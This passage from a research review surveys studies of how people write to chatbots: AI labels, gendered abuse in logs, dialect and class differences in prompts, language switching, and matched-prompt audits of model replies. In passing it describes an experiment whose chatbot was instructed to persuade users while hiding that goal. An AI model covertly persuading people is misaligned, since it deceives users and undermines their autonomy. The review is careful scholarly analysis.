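In two large experiments, an AI label had no detectable effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent label identifying it as AI. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also didn't change how warmly people felt towards the chatbot.

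The likely reason is that participants learned nothing new from the label, since 98% to 99% knew they had talked to an AI even without it. A third group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included persuading them and hiding that goal. In this group, the shift in opinion fell to 6.3 points. These participants also reported more counterarguing and sent slightly more messages than people who saw no label (3.4 against 3.0).

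The other experiment, reported in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), added a bot to some group discussions. Groups of four or five people discussed for ten minutes whether health care should use AI, and the bot raised an argument that nobody had mentioned three times per discussion. In the second of two studies, with 2,611 people, groups without the bot mentioned 15.4 different arguments on average, compared with 17.4 in groups with a bot called "Alex (Moderator)" and 16.6 in groups with "Alex (AI Moderator)".

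The difference between the two moderators was not statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence than Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's. The estimated effect on each participant's arguments was about a third smaller with the AI label, so the label may have mattered a little. Vuk and colleagues also counted only arguments and did not measure tone or wording. Participants were mostly writing for each other and still had several human readers when the moderator was labelled as AI, so audience design would predict little change in how they wrote.

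These results suggest that information about a partner matters when it changes who people think will read their words or what they think the reader wants. Lisa's customers learned that an employee might be reading. Goergen's participants drew their own conclusions about what an AI would reward. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's label only confirmed what people already knew. The word game played by Cazalets and colleagues fits this explanation less well, because a false label made no detectable difference. However, the game rewarded players for matching a word, not for making an impression.

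The effect does not seem to require high stakes. Lisa's customers had little to gain from impressing an employee they would never meet. In Goergen and colleagues' research, the effect was 0.44 standard deviations for an imaginary college application and 0.25 for the job on Upwork. Because the measures differed, these results do not show that real stakes weaken the effect, but they do not suggest that real stakes strengthen it either.

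Even a short experiment can detect changes that people can decide on before the conversation begins, such as writing full sentences or trying to look analytical. Picking up a chatbot's tone presumably takes longer, so an eight-minute map task is a weak test of what months of daily use might do. The slow drift that Chen, Guan and Jeong found in logs was small even over ten turns. A trial as long as Fang and colleagues' could test the effect of longer use by keeping the topics the same, varying only the chatbot's tone, and comparing users' messages from the first week with those from the last.

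The task also limits how much people adapt their language. Someone asking for directions to an embassy has far fewer choices about how to present themselves than someone describing themselves to an employer. Experiments on directions will therefore tend to find less adaptation than experiments on job applications, whatever people think of the machine.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. This will probably do little to change how people write to chatbots that are obviously chatbots. A notice that employees may read the conversation would be more likely to affect their writing.

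## How users treat chatbots given a gender or ethnicity

Users may think of a chatbot as a man or a woman even when they know it is a machine. Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, cite research in which people usually saw ChatGPT as male, but could see it as female when the researchers emphasised its emotional support. Users who apply prejudices about gender or ethnicity to a chatbot might insult it more, flirt with it or put less effort into their messages.

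Nobody has shown whether users write differently to an LLM chatbot depending on the gender or ethnicity it is given. The studies below that counted gendered abuse in users' messages all looked at older systems. The recent experiments measured choices in a game or reactions to ready-made replies, and none of them compared what people write to the same model under different names, voices or dialects.

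### Sexual and abusive messages to older chatbots

De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, analysed what people typed to Jabberwacky, an entertainment chatbot. About 10% of the word stems (words without their endings) were abusive, and about 11% of the sample dealt with hard-core sex. In one exchange, which De Angeli (2009) reproduces in *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents*, a user swears at Jabberwacky, which asks whether the user likes cake. The user then starts a long pornographic conversation. Since people will talk like this to a chatbot that does nothing to invite it, researchers can't infer sexism from a high rate of sexual messages to a female chatbot without also knowing the rate for a male one.

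In *Gender Affordances of Conversational Agents*, Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) compared the logs of nine chatbots. Three male and three female characters had a visible body, one of each gender had none, and the ninth was a robot. Using a dictionary of sexual slang and derogatory terms, they found that the female chatbots received more sexual attention and more swear words. The conversations differed by gender more in style than in topic. The logs are direct evidence of users' language, but we can't tell from them whether the chatbot's gender caused the difference, because people who want to talk about sex may seek out a female character.

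The largest of these older studies is *ConvAbuse*, by Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021). Eight students of gender studies labelled 6,837 messages to three systems, and at least three students judged each message.

| System | Purpose | Gender cues | Period | Labels marked abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alana v2 | Social conversation | Female name and voice | 2017–2018 | 27.2% |
| ELIZA | Imitating a therapist | Female-sounding name | 2002–2007 | 21.2% |
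| CarbonBot | Selling carbon offsets for flights | None | 2019–2020 | 6.7% |

The figures in the last column are not directly comparable, because the researchers used lists of offensive words to find abusive messages to Alana and ELIZA but labelled every message sent to CarbonBot. The kinds of abuse are more informative. Across the three systems, sexual harassment made up about 40% of the abusive examples, sexism 19% and insults about intelligence 12%. Alana received significantly more sexual harassment and sexism than the other two, which received more insults about their intelligence.

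The differences were fairly small, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16 for Alana against CarbonBot and 0.22 for Alana against ELIZA. The tests also appear to count each student's label separately, even though several labels describe the same message, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that a female name alone may not provoke much stereotyping, because ELIZA had one too. That is possible, but people spoke to Alana, whereas they typed to ELIZA, and did so more than a decade earlier. Someone chatting for fun may also behave differently from someone trying out a simulated therapist.

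### Hostility towards LLM chatbots

Hostility seems much rarer in logs from LLM chatbots. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the 2023 collection in which many users were comparing models. They estimate that users mistreated the chatbot in 0.90% of their messages, for instance with insults, threats, sexual pressure or attempts to override its rules.

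Results from Zeng and colleagues, who did not compare chatbots by gender, show that comparisons between systems can be misleading. A moderation program flagged harassment or hate in 0.54% of conversations with the least affected model and 7.21% with the most affected. Most of this gap was already present in the first message, before the model had written anything. The rate in first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03%, while the rate after a reply ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. Some models either attracted more hostile users or led people to plan a more hostile opening. Either could also explain why Alana received more sexual harassment than ELIZA.

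Counting offensive words can also overstate abuse. Zeng and colleagues used a language model to check messages they had flagged with word patterns. Only 9 of 78 messages flagged for profanity and 1 of 76 flagged for identity-based hate were genuine cases aimed at the chatbot. The false alarms included fiction, quotations and code. Users of older chatbots probably pasted in less of this material, so Brahnam and De Angeli's dictionary may have worked better on the logs they studied. In today's logs, the same method could misclassify a request to edit a crime novel as abuse.

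### A game with partners labelled by gender

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri assigned partners to participants, which avoided the problem of who chooses which chatbot. They had 402 people in Britain play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting while the other cooperates. The researchers labelled each partner as a human or an AI bot, and as female, male, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

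| Partner | Female | Male | Non-binary | No gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled human | 62.2% | 39.1% | 52.5% | 49.0% |
| Labelled AI | 55.0% | 40.3% | 47.5% | 48.5% |

People favoured female partners over male ones by 23 percentage points when the partner was supposedly human and by 15 when it was supposedly an AI, so the gender bias carried over to machines. The bias may have been weaker with AIs, but an overall test found no significant difference between the human and AI patterns. When each of the four genders was compared separately, only the drop for female partners, from 62.2% with humans to 55.0% with AIs, was significant (p = 0.038), and it would not remain so after a standard correction for four comparisons.

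Participants also predicted whether their partner would cooperate. Someone who defects while expecting cooperation is exploiting the partner, whereas someone who expects defection may only be protecting themselves. Among those who defected against a female partner, human or AI, 48.6% had expected cooperation, compared with 18.4% for male partners. Bazazi and colleagues conclude that people's readiness to exploit a partner depends on the partner's gender, and that this carries over to AI.

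Their percentages also support a milder interpretation. They imply that participants expected cooperation from about 73% of female partners and 40% of male partners. When participants expected cooperation, they defected about 28% of the time, whether the partner was female or male. So they took advantage of female partners more often because they more often expected them to cooperate. That expectation is a stereotype, and it put female partners at a disadvantage, but it is different from being more willing to exploit women.

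The difference between human and AI partners is clearer. Exploitation accounted for 41.1% of defections against AI partners and 29.9% of those against humans. According to the paper's summary, people distrusted male-labelled AI more than male-labelled humans, but in its detailed results, distrust was most common toward male-labelled humans.

Participants in this experiment only chose between "go team" and "go solo" and never exchanged a message with their partner. People who expect a female chatbot to be accommodating might also thank it less or press it harder after a refusal, but someone would have to test that. *A Cracked Mirror* (Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, 2026), a study of how people perceive gender performance by LLMs, uses a suitable format in which participants chat with a model by text for three minutes. The participant writes first, so a researcher who randomly varied the model's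 name could compare opening messages written before the model had replied.

A chatbot without a name may still seem to have a gender. *HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) used an older language model to measure how much more likely chatbots' replies were after "he said" or "she said" than after "it said". Replies that sounded more human by this measure also tended to sound more feminine and lower in status. These scores describe the chatbots' language, not the users', and partly reflect stereotypes in the older model.

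### Chatbots that use a minority dialect

Researchers studying dialect have mostly asked whether people like a chatbot that talks as they do. For *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang, the words and phrases used mainly by LGBTQ+ people. Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. A simulated chatbot offered help in standard English for one video and in the participant's own dialect or slang for the other. Participants could use its response or work out the answer alone. The researchers withheld the chatbot's suggested answers, so participants had to judge it by how it talked.

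The table shows which version did better and by how many standard deviations.

| Measure | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the chatbot | Standard, 0.12 | No clear difference |
| Trust | Standard, 0.19 | No clear difference |
| Satisfaction | Standard, 0.20 | No clear difference |
| Low frustration | Standard, 0.21 | Standard, 0.25 |
| Sense of a social presence | No clear difference | Slang, 0.23 |
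| Overall preference | Standard, 0.44 | No clear difference |

Speakers of African American English clearly preferred the standard version when they had to choose, but the version had only a tiny effect on whether they used the chatbot's help. Basoah and colleagues had expected the opposite on nearly every measure.

Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, had three language models rewrite the chatbot's side of 100 ready-made dialogues in light, medium and heavy African American English. Twelve students who often use the dialect rated the written versions. They gave Standard English the highest ratings, by especially large margins for trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role, and their ratings generally fell as the dialect became heavier.

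The results were different for speech. Eight students compared versions in a synthetic African American voice with standard English in a standard American voice. The African American voice scored higher than the standard voice on warmth, similarity to the rater and willingness to engage when it used light dialect, and lower when it used heavy dialect. It scored highest with standard English wording, so the voice seems to have helped more than the dialect did. However, Finch and colleagues based each voice on a single short recording, so the students may have simply preferred one speaker.

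Neither study measured users' wording. Basoah's participants clicked a button and later explained their preferences to the researchers, and Finch's students judged conversations they had not taken part in.

### Why speakers may prefer a standard-English chatbot

One explanation is that the models imitate the dialect badly. The heavy versions in Finch's study averaged more than three phonetic changes per turn, such as spellings meant to suggest pronunciation, and raters found these versions the most offensive. Raters also noted that most of the models sounded like a young man, although the intended character was a middle-aged woman. One of Basoah's participants wrote that the chatbot's dialect "sounds like a joke and not natural". Basoah and colleagues had kept only phrases that at least four out of five checkers identified as African American English, but checkers can also recognize the dialect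 in a caricature.

Better imitation might not be enough, though. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) showed three models examples of African American English, then had them continue passages of real speech and social media posts. 228 Black Americans judged continuations by people and by models without knowing which were which. They found the models' dialect about as authentic as transcripts of real speakers, and did not consider it mocking or offensive. Models could therefore produce convincing dialect when researchers prompted them well, but this does not show that the phrases in the other two studies were equally good, or that people would welcome convincing dialect from something they know is a machine.

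The other main explanation is that users have learned to expect standard English from machines. Speakers who already adjust their dialect for technology have good reason to expect it. One of Basoah's participants said the standard version "sounds normal and like an actual AI". Others called it clear, professional or reliable, and one contrasted it with a chatbot that did not know "how to speak proper English". That last comment also repeats a common prejudice against the dialect itself.

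How people feel about a chatbot using dialect also depends on the setting. In a survey of 104 Black Americans, Sandoval and colleagues found that people leaned towards standard English for formal uses such as email and were more open to dialect for casual ones such as text messages. Many wanted to make that choice themselves. Basoah's experiment involved answering factual questions about a video, which is closer to a formal use, so it may have tested the dialect where people wanted it least.

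A third objection, which would remain even if the imitation were perfect, is that the machine is claiming an identity it does not have. One participant disliked the idea of AI using African American English "especially if it is being programmed by someone who isn't Black". This objection may help to explain why speakers of queer slang were more tolerant. Basoah and colleagues point out that people usually learn African American English from their families but pick up queer slang later in life. If users simply expected all machines to speak standard English, both groups should have preferred it.

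Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky's work suggests that some of the resistance may have little to do with dialect. Across more than 400,000 examples, they found that users preferred replies that sounded less human, partly because pleasantries such as "happy to help" add words but no information. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Basoah and colleagues put friendly phrases in both versions, but the dialect may have made those phrases sound even more human.

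Clumsy imitation is a good explanation for the poor ratings of heavy dialect. It explains less well why standard English also beat the lighter written versions, where the setting and people's expectations probably matter more. Finch's spoken results fit both explanations, because the most successful version used a Black voice but didn't require the models to produce dialect. Researchers could separate the two explanations by having speakers of the dialect write the replies and telling half the participants that a chatbot wrote them. If those participants liked the replies less, the quality of the imitation could not be the reason.

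All three dialect studies recruited Black Americans or speakers of the dialect being studied, so they cannot show how other people would treat a chatbot that sounded Black. The ConvAbuse messages offer little help because Cercas Curry and colleagues describe no ethnic identity for any of the three systems. Racism made up less than 5% of the abusive examples and mostly targeted third parties. A direct test would give users of different ethnicities the same spoken replies in randomly assigned voices and compare what the users said back.

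## Differences between social groups in how they address chatbots

The main evidence on social class comes from *The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025). The researchers surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States and collected 6,482 prompts they had sent to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Participants rated their own class on the MacArthur scale, a picture of a ladder with the best-off people in society on rung 10 and the worst-off on rung 1. The researchers counted rungs 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle class and 8 to 10 as upper class.

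The scale measures where people feel they stand rather than their income. Most people compare themselves with those around them and choose a rung near the middle, so a lawyer with richer colleagues might choose rung 6. So many participants in the first main round of the survey were middle-class that the researchers then recruited another 380 people from the two ends of the ladder.

| Measure | Lower class | Middle class | Upper class | Statistically significant difference |
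|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per prompt | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 | Lower and upper |
| Concreteness of words, from 1 to 5 | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 | Upper and the other two |
| Prompts with a greeting, thanks or "please" | 6.34% | 5.08% | 4.29% | None |
| Prompts with technical jargon | 3.32% | 4.16% | 4.94% | None |
| Prompts with a verb | 63.04% | 64.98% | 63.42% | None |

On average, lower-class participants' prompts were 47% longer than upper-class participants'. Bassignana and colleagues suggest that upper-class people have wider vocabularies and so need fewer words. But they found no significant difference between the classes in the variety of words used in prompts. Pasted text can also distort an average. One pasted document of 900 words would raise the average length of 100 short prompts by about nine words, which is the whole gap between the lower and upper classes. Medians would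 show whether typical prompts differ as much, but the researchers report only averages.

The concreteness scores come from a list of 40,000 English words that people rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The sociologist Basil Bernstein argued in 1960 that upper-class families encourage abstract language more than lower-class families do, and Bassignana and colleagues see the same pattern in the prompts. But the gap is tiny, about the same as the change in an 18-word prompt's average score when one word rated 2.5 is replaced with one rated 4.1.

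The paper's summary also links lower class to treating chatbots more like humans, for instance by writing "hello" and "thank you". Lower-class users' prompts did contain such words more often, but the difference was about two prompts in a hundred and not statistically significant. The researchers searched for only five words, "thank", "thanks", "please", "hi" and "hello". In a separate analysis of the words most typical of each class, "kindly" ranked first for the upper class and "hello" appeared on the middle-class list. Those results were not significant either, but they give some reason to think that a longer list of polite words might have produced a different pattern.

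Finally, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a writer's class from the words in a prompt, ignoring their order. Its macro-F1 score was 39.25 out of 100, compared with 25.02 for a baseline that always predicted the most common class. F1 combines how often the classifier was right when it predicted a class with how many of that class's prompts it found, and macro-F1 is the average for the three classes. The baseline is easy to beat because it scores zero for the two classes it never predicts. Guessing at random, in proportion to how common each class is, would score about 33. The classifier scored only 6 points higher, so a single prompt is weak evidence of its writer's class.

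### Different tasks or different styles

The classifier probably relied partly on subject matter. When asking about money, one lower-class participant wanted the best way to reduce a debt, and an upper-class participant wanted to know how long to invest for. These questions differ much more in topic than in style. Upper-class participants also wrote groups of prompts about inclusivity and workplace communication, which require more abstract words than a question about reheating chicken wings.

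Middle- and upper-class participants also reported using chatbots more for writing, coding and data analysis, and lower-class participants more for brainstorming, general knowledge and conversation. Similarly, in the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), people with a degree had 86% higher odds of using LLMs for practical tasks. Bassignana and colleagues did not compare people of different classes doing the same task, so tasks could account for much of the difference in length and concreteness.

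Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, give another reason to suspect this. They had Kimi K2.6, a large language model, guess facts about users from 7,481 conversations in PRISM, the collection with participants from 75 countries. It got the user's level of education right about 33% of the time, no better than picking one of the three levels at random. Topics did vary with education; for example, people with more education were more likely to discuss travel. Education is not the same as class, and many PRISM participants were instructed to discuss controversial subjects or their values, which may have hidden differences that everyday requests would reveal. Still, if educated people had a distinctive way of writing to chatbots, a strong model should have done better than chance.

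Experience may also explain the gap in prompt length. Lower-class participants used chatbots less often, and people who use them every day may have learned that a short prompt is usually enough. If so, the gap would shrink as the less frequent users gained practice.

The most serious limit is that Bassignana and colleagues have no messages from the same people to other humans, so perhaps none of the classes changed their language for the chatbot. Someone who gives a chatbot 27 words of background may give a shop assistant just as much.

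Social media posts provide some evidence for this. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected posts from Reddit communities about poverty and frugality to represent the lower class, and from communities about pastimes such as golf and sailing to represent the upper class. The upper-class writers used fewer words here too, although they were writing to people rather than chatbots. Their posts averaged about 135 tokens, while the lower-class posts averaged about 159, or 18% more.

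The gap in prompts was much larger, at 47%, but the difference between the two gaps can't be treated as a change in how people write when they talk to chatbots. The researchers left out posts of fewer than 50 words, which narrows the gap in posts, and the posts and prompts came from different people. A person asking strangers for help with debt also has more to explain than one showing off a boat. Still, the comparison suggests that at least part of the class difference in prompt length comes from how people ordinarily write.

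### Gender in real prompts

Research on gender and language describes many supposed differences, such as women using more hedges and indirect requests. Researchers sometimes use these differences to build test prompts. *It's How You Ask* (2026), for example, added features associated with women to workplace requests from WildChat. Such prompts can be used to test models, but they don't establish that women write to chatbots this way.

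For *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) collected 90 real conversations in which students and scientific staff asked chatbots for help with Python programming, and compared the prompts of 15 men and 13 women. They found no significant gender difference in length, spelling or punctuation. Women used more personal pronouns and more modal verbs that soften a request, such as "can" and "could". "Can you" was the women's most common pair of words, at 1.38 per 100 words, but was not among the men's top three. Men's prompts were somewhat more direct, but this difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

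These findings are not fully independent. "Can you fix this?" contains a pronoun and a modal verb and is also an indirect request, so a habit of writing "can you" would raise all three measures. Men and women in the sample also differed in other ways. More of the men had work experience and used LLMs daily, while more of the women were still students. Most participants were advanced speakers of English as a second language, who may have learned "can you" as the standard way to ask for something.

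A trained classifier could barely tell the men's prompts from the women's. On 79 prompts from a second group of participants, it was right 62% of the time. Always guessing "man" would have been right 58% of the time, so the classifier got only about three more prompts right. The words it relied on to identify women included "thanks", "please" and "can". For men, they included "hashtags", a word related more to the programming task than to masculinity.

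Other evidence suggests the differences are small. Janzen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Mashburn and others that found no significant gender differences in the politeness, formality or length of prompts. In the embassy experiment described earlier, gender made no detectable difference to how much people wrote. Kimi K2.6 did a little better at guessing gender than education from the PRISM conversations. It guessed gender correctly about 59% of the time, against 50% for always guessing the most common answer. But it may have relied on the topics of conversation, since women in PRISM talked more about recipes and holiday planning, and men more about AI and popular culture.

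Even gender differences in topic may be less reliable than they seem. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) analysed 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Many gaps between men and women looked sizeable, but only two remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Women in India used ChatGPT for coursework more than men did (26% of conversations, against 18%), and men in Brazil used it for programming and technology more than women did.

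Women's indirect requests to chatbots resemble how women write to people in some settings. In *Examining Gender and Power on Wikipedia Through Face and Politeness* (2024), a study of discussions between Wikipedia editors, women's comments were polite more often than men's, with more thanks and apologies and fewer demands. So the women in Janzen's study may have addressed chatbots the way they usually address people.

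The women may also have dropped more of their usual politeness than the men did. Suppose a woman asks a colleague, "Sorry to bother you, could you have a look at this when you get a moment?" and asks a chatbot, "Can you fix this?" A man writes "Fix this" to both. The woman still looks more polite in the chatbot's logs, although only she has changed how she writes. Zhang and Yu found that customers in general are less polite to chatbots than to human agents, so such cases may be common.

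### Speaking to a voice assistant

Better evidence that a group shifts its language comes from speech. For *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments* (2024), Cohn, Mengesha, Lahav and Heldreth recorded 19 Black adults asking the same questions as if to a voice assistant, to a friend or relative, and to a stranger (AIP Publishing, *Machine Listening*, 2024). Participants spoke more slowly and varied their pitch less when addressing the imagined assistant than when addressing the friend or relative or the stranger.

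The same people spoke to all three, so the shift is real, and the comparison with strangers means it is not just the formality people adopt outside their own circle. But the study included only speakers of African American English. People of many backgrounds speak more slowly and loudly to voice technology, so the result does not establish that speakers of African American English adjust more than others do.

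Black speakers would have good reason to adjust their speech when talking to machines. Sandoval and colleagues cite a test in which speech recognition systems from companies including Apple, Amazon and Google got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. In Cohn and Mengesha's study, however, how often participants reported errors did not explain their adjustments. Perhaps people learn one way of talking to machines and use it every time, regardless of recent errors. But the study had little chance of detecting a link, because it had only 19 participants and all of them had experienced problems with voice technology.

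*Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities* (Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 19 speakers of African American English about the "invisible labor" of getting technology to understand them. One participant said that "you have to alter your voice to make it more white sounding". Another had bought a smart speaker but left the talking to a daughter because the device never understood. A researcher who interviewed Black patients had to correct automatic transcripts by hand, which slowed the work down.

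The interviews took place between July and September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and mostly concerned voice assistants. Text chatbots don't mishear users, but one complaint did involve typing. A participant who used the writing program Grammarly asked why it treated African American English as a typo, adding, "I meant what I said." A chatbot could cause the same annoyance if it were asked to shorten an email and also corrected the user's dialect without saying so.

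### Switching to English

In typed chat, the clearest sign of a group shift is a change of language. In *Beyond Bilingual*, Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026) studied 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole called Papiamentu or Papiamento. The students named the language they mainly use in each of four settings.

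| Setting | Most common language | Share of students naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | Papiamentu/o | 83.3% |
| Family | Papiamentu/o | 73.8% |
| University | Dutch | 59.5% |
| AI systems | English | 66.7% |

The students used English more than any other language only when talking to AI. This is hard to explain as ordinary formality, since the language of formal study was Dutch. Bush and colleagues suggest that the students expected chatbots to work best in English, because models are trained on far more English text than Papiamentu/o. They also cite research by Choi and others in which multilingual people avoided languages they did not expect a conversational agent to handle.

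The students then had two five-minute typed conversations with a chatbot, the first about university and the second about local food and culture. English was the most common language in both. On average, 15% of a student's messages were in Papiamentu/o or Spanish in the first conversation and 24% in the second, though the increase was not statistically significant across the whole sample (p = 0.08). The chatbot opened every conversation in English, and some students may have replied in English only because it did. The conversation about food and culture always came second, and by then students might have discovered that the chatbot could reply in Papiamentu/o. Either of these factors could have affected the results as much as the topic did.

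Students who said they were more familiar with AI switched languages less often. They may have learned that English works best, or got used to treating it as the language for computers. The students did not report being less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person, but their answers to the two questions on this were inconsistent, so that result is weak evidence.

In a larger set of conversations, topic largely explained what could look like a choice of language made for the chatbot. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data from India, 88.6% of conversations in which people gave ChatGPT a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of those in which they mainly expressed feelings or reflections. Nigeria and Pakistan had smaller gaps in the same direction. But when the researchers compared conversations on the same subject, the typical gap was less than one percentage point.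 People wrote about code and CVs in English, and about religion and relationships more often in other languages, much as they might with a human.

Switching to English can make a chatbot's answers worse. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of questions rooted in particular cultures, models answered 36.4% of the questions correctly in English translation, about 8 percentage points less than in the original languages. A student might therefore get a worse answer by asking in English about a dish from Curaçao, even if English works better for a question about statistics.

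Much less is known about how people adapt when they write to a chatbot in English as a second language. Their English seems to remain recognisable. Kimi K2.6 predicted seven characteristics of people from their PRISM conversations and had the clearest success with English proficiency, at about 70% correct compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. This does not show whether second-language speakers adapt, because they would be easy to spot whether they simplified every sentence for the chatbot or wrote as usual. None of these studies compared their English messages to chatbots with their English messages to people.

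### When adapting is a burden

Most people change their language for listeners many times a day without minding. It becomes a burden when they have to do it to get something that others get without the effort. A student in Curaçao who discusses her thesis with a chatbot in English because her reading is in English has made an ordinary choice, and might do the same with a classmate. Another of Bush's students told the chatbot in Papiamentu about liking hot dogs and pastechi, a local pastry. The chatbot answered in Spanish, so the student had to send an extra message in English, "Speak Papiamentu!", which an English speaker would not have needed to do.

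The same person can welcome an adjustment in one setting and resent it in another. One of Cunningham's participants turned automatic correction off for text messages but loved it for work emails, where it saved effort in meeting a standard that employers had set. Sandoval's survey found a similar split between formal and casual writing. One could reasonably object that the standard is unfair to speakers of the dialect and that software enforcing it makes the standard harder to change, but this objection is mainly about employers. A chatbot adds a separate burden when it requires standard English from someone who is writing only to the chatbot.

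Asking dialect speakers whether they prefer to write standard English to chatbots doesn't show whether they choose it freely, because years of trouble with machines may have shaped the preference. Still, many grew up with both varieties and enjoy having the choice. To learn whether chatbots' limitations affect how people write, researchers could give randomly chosen dialect speakers a chatbot shown to handle their dialect as well as standard English, and compare them after a few weeks with speakers who used an ordinary chatbot. If the first group used much more dialect, the ordinary chatbot's limitations had been holding speakers back. If both groups kept to standard English, the reason would more likely be habit, preference or pressure from elsewhere.

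The size of a shift is also a poor measure of the effort it takes. A fluent bilingual can change language easily, while someone unsure of their English may take five minutes to write a sentence that ends up looking ordinary. It would be better to measure how long people take to compose a message, how often they rephrase it and how many requests they abandon. Cunningham and colleagues suggest counting how often users correct a system's output or switch to the standard language. Even those counts would miss people who have given up, such as the participant who left it to a daughter to use the smart speaker.

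By this standard, the class and gender differences in prompts are not burdens in themselves. A lower-class user who writes 27 words may be giving useful detail, and a woman who writes "can you" is probably writing as she always does. Either would be at a disadvantage only if the chatbot gave worse answers to prompts in that style.

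## How models answer different ways of writing

The best evidence on whether models give worse answers to some ways of writing comes from matched-prompt audits, in which researchers send a model the same request in two wordings. Researchers can't answer this question from chat logs, because people who write differently also tend to ask for different things.

Even well-matched prompts can give misleading results if they look like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models produced a different mix of genders when a prompt looked more like a test of gender bias, and that making them choose between fixed options tended to amplify the bias. Audits based on everyday requests probably better reflect what users get.

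### Workplace requests in two styles

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field took 427 real requests from WildChat: 200 for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. They had GPT-4 rewrite each request in two ways. One version used features that sociolinguists have associated with women, including hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", adjectives such as "lovely", and "we" in place of direct demands. The other version was more direct and used "I" and neutral adjectives. They then gave both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model.

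The women-associated versions generally got plainer and less formal replies. All four models wrote emails that were easier to read for these versions. The table shows GPT-4's averages. The formality score rises as a text uses more nouns and fewer verbs, and the reading grade estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs.

| GPT-4's replies | Women-associated prompts | Men-associated prompts |
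|---|---|---|
| Emails, formality | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Emails, reading grade | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Job applications, formality | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Job applications, reading grade | 13.3 | 13.7 |

These differences are statistically significant but small. The gap in reading grade is less than half a school year.

The paper's summary also describes the replies as shorter, but word count differed significantly in only one of the twelve combinations of model and document, GPT-4's emails. Those emails also had a more varied vocabulary when the prompt was in the women-associated style, contrary to the other measures. This may be a side effect of length, since shorter texts repeat fewer words. Resignation letters showed few differences, but a sample of 27 pairs makes differences hard to detect. The paper's text reports a significant gap in the letters' formality, while its detailed results give a p-value of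 0.239.

Replies to both groups of prompts were about equally polite, even though the women-associated prompts were at least seven times as dense in polite expressions. The models seem to have fitted politeness to the document rather than to the request. If so, they could presumably learn to do the same with formality.

Van Koevering and Field also added "Sign off as" and a common man's or woman's name to each prompt, but this did not significantly change any of the measures either. GPT-4 therefore wrote more plainly in response to the prompt's style rather than the writer's apparent gender, and a man who hedges would probably get the same plain email as a woman who does. The paper suggests that models may still use style as a proxy for gender, because both were easiest to detect in the same layer of a small Llama model. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity identified the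 style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. But the paper also concludes that the two are largely separate within that layer, so the shared location is weak evidence that models use one as a proxy for the other.

### Mirroring and missing realism

Models match their users' wording strongly in real conversations, so GPT-4 may just have been copying the style of the prompts. To test this, Van Koevering and Field used each prompt's score on a measure to predict the reply's score on the same measure. The prompt's readability explained 25% of the variation in the readability of job applications, and no measure of the prompts explained more than 34% of the variation in the replies. They conclude that simple mirroring cannot account for the results.

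Mirroring could explain the whole readability gap between the two styles even if it explains only 25% of all the variation in readability. Much of that variation exists because people apply for different jobs, and the gap is only a small part of it. A better test would hold the prompt's readability constant and check how much of the gap remained.

The paper's other test is more convincing. Some features carried over from prompt to reply. For example, emails contained an average of 1.5 hedges, such as "maybe", after a women-associated prompt and 1.0 after a men-associated one. But the carried-over features accounted for only part of the gap, and only on a few measures. GPT-4 seems to have changed its style in more ways than by copying features of the prompt.

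A bigger problem is that the study compared fairly normal men-associated rewrites with rather odd women-associated ones. Three people rated the prompts' realism from 1 to 5. Real prompts averaged 4.37 and the rewrites 3.84 overall, but the men-associated rewrites scored 4.33 and the women-associated ones 3.35.

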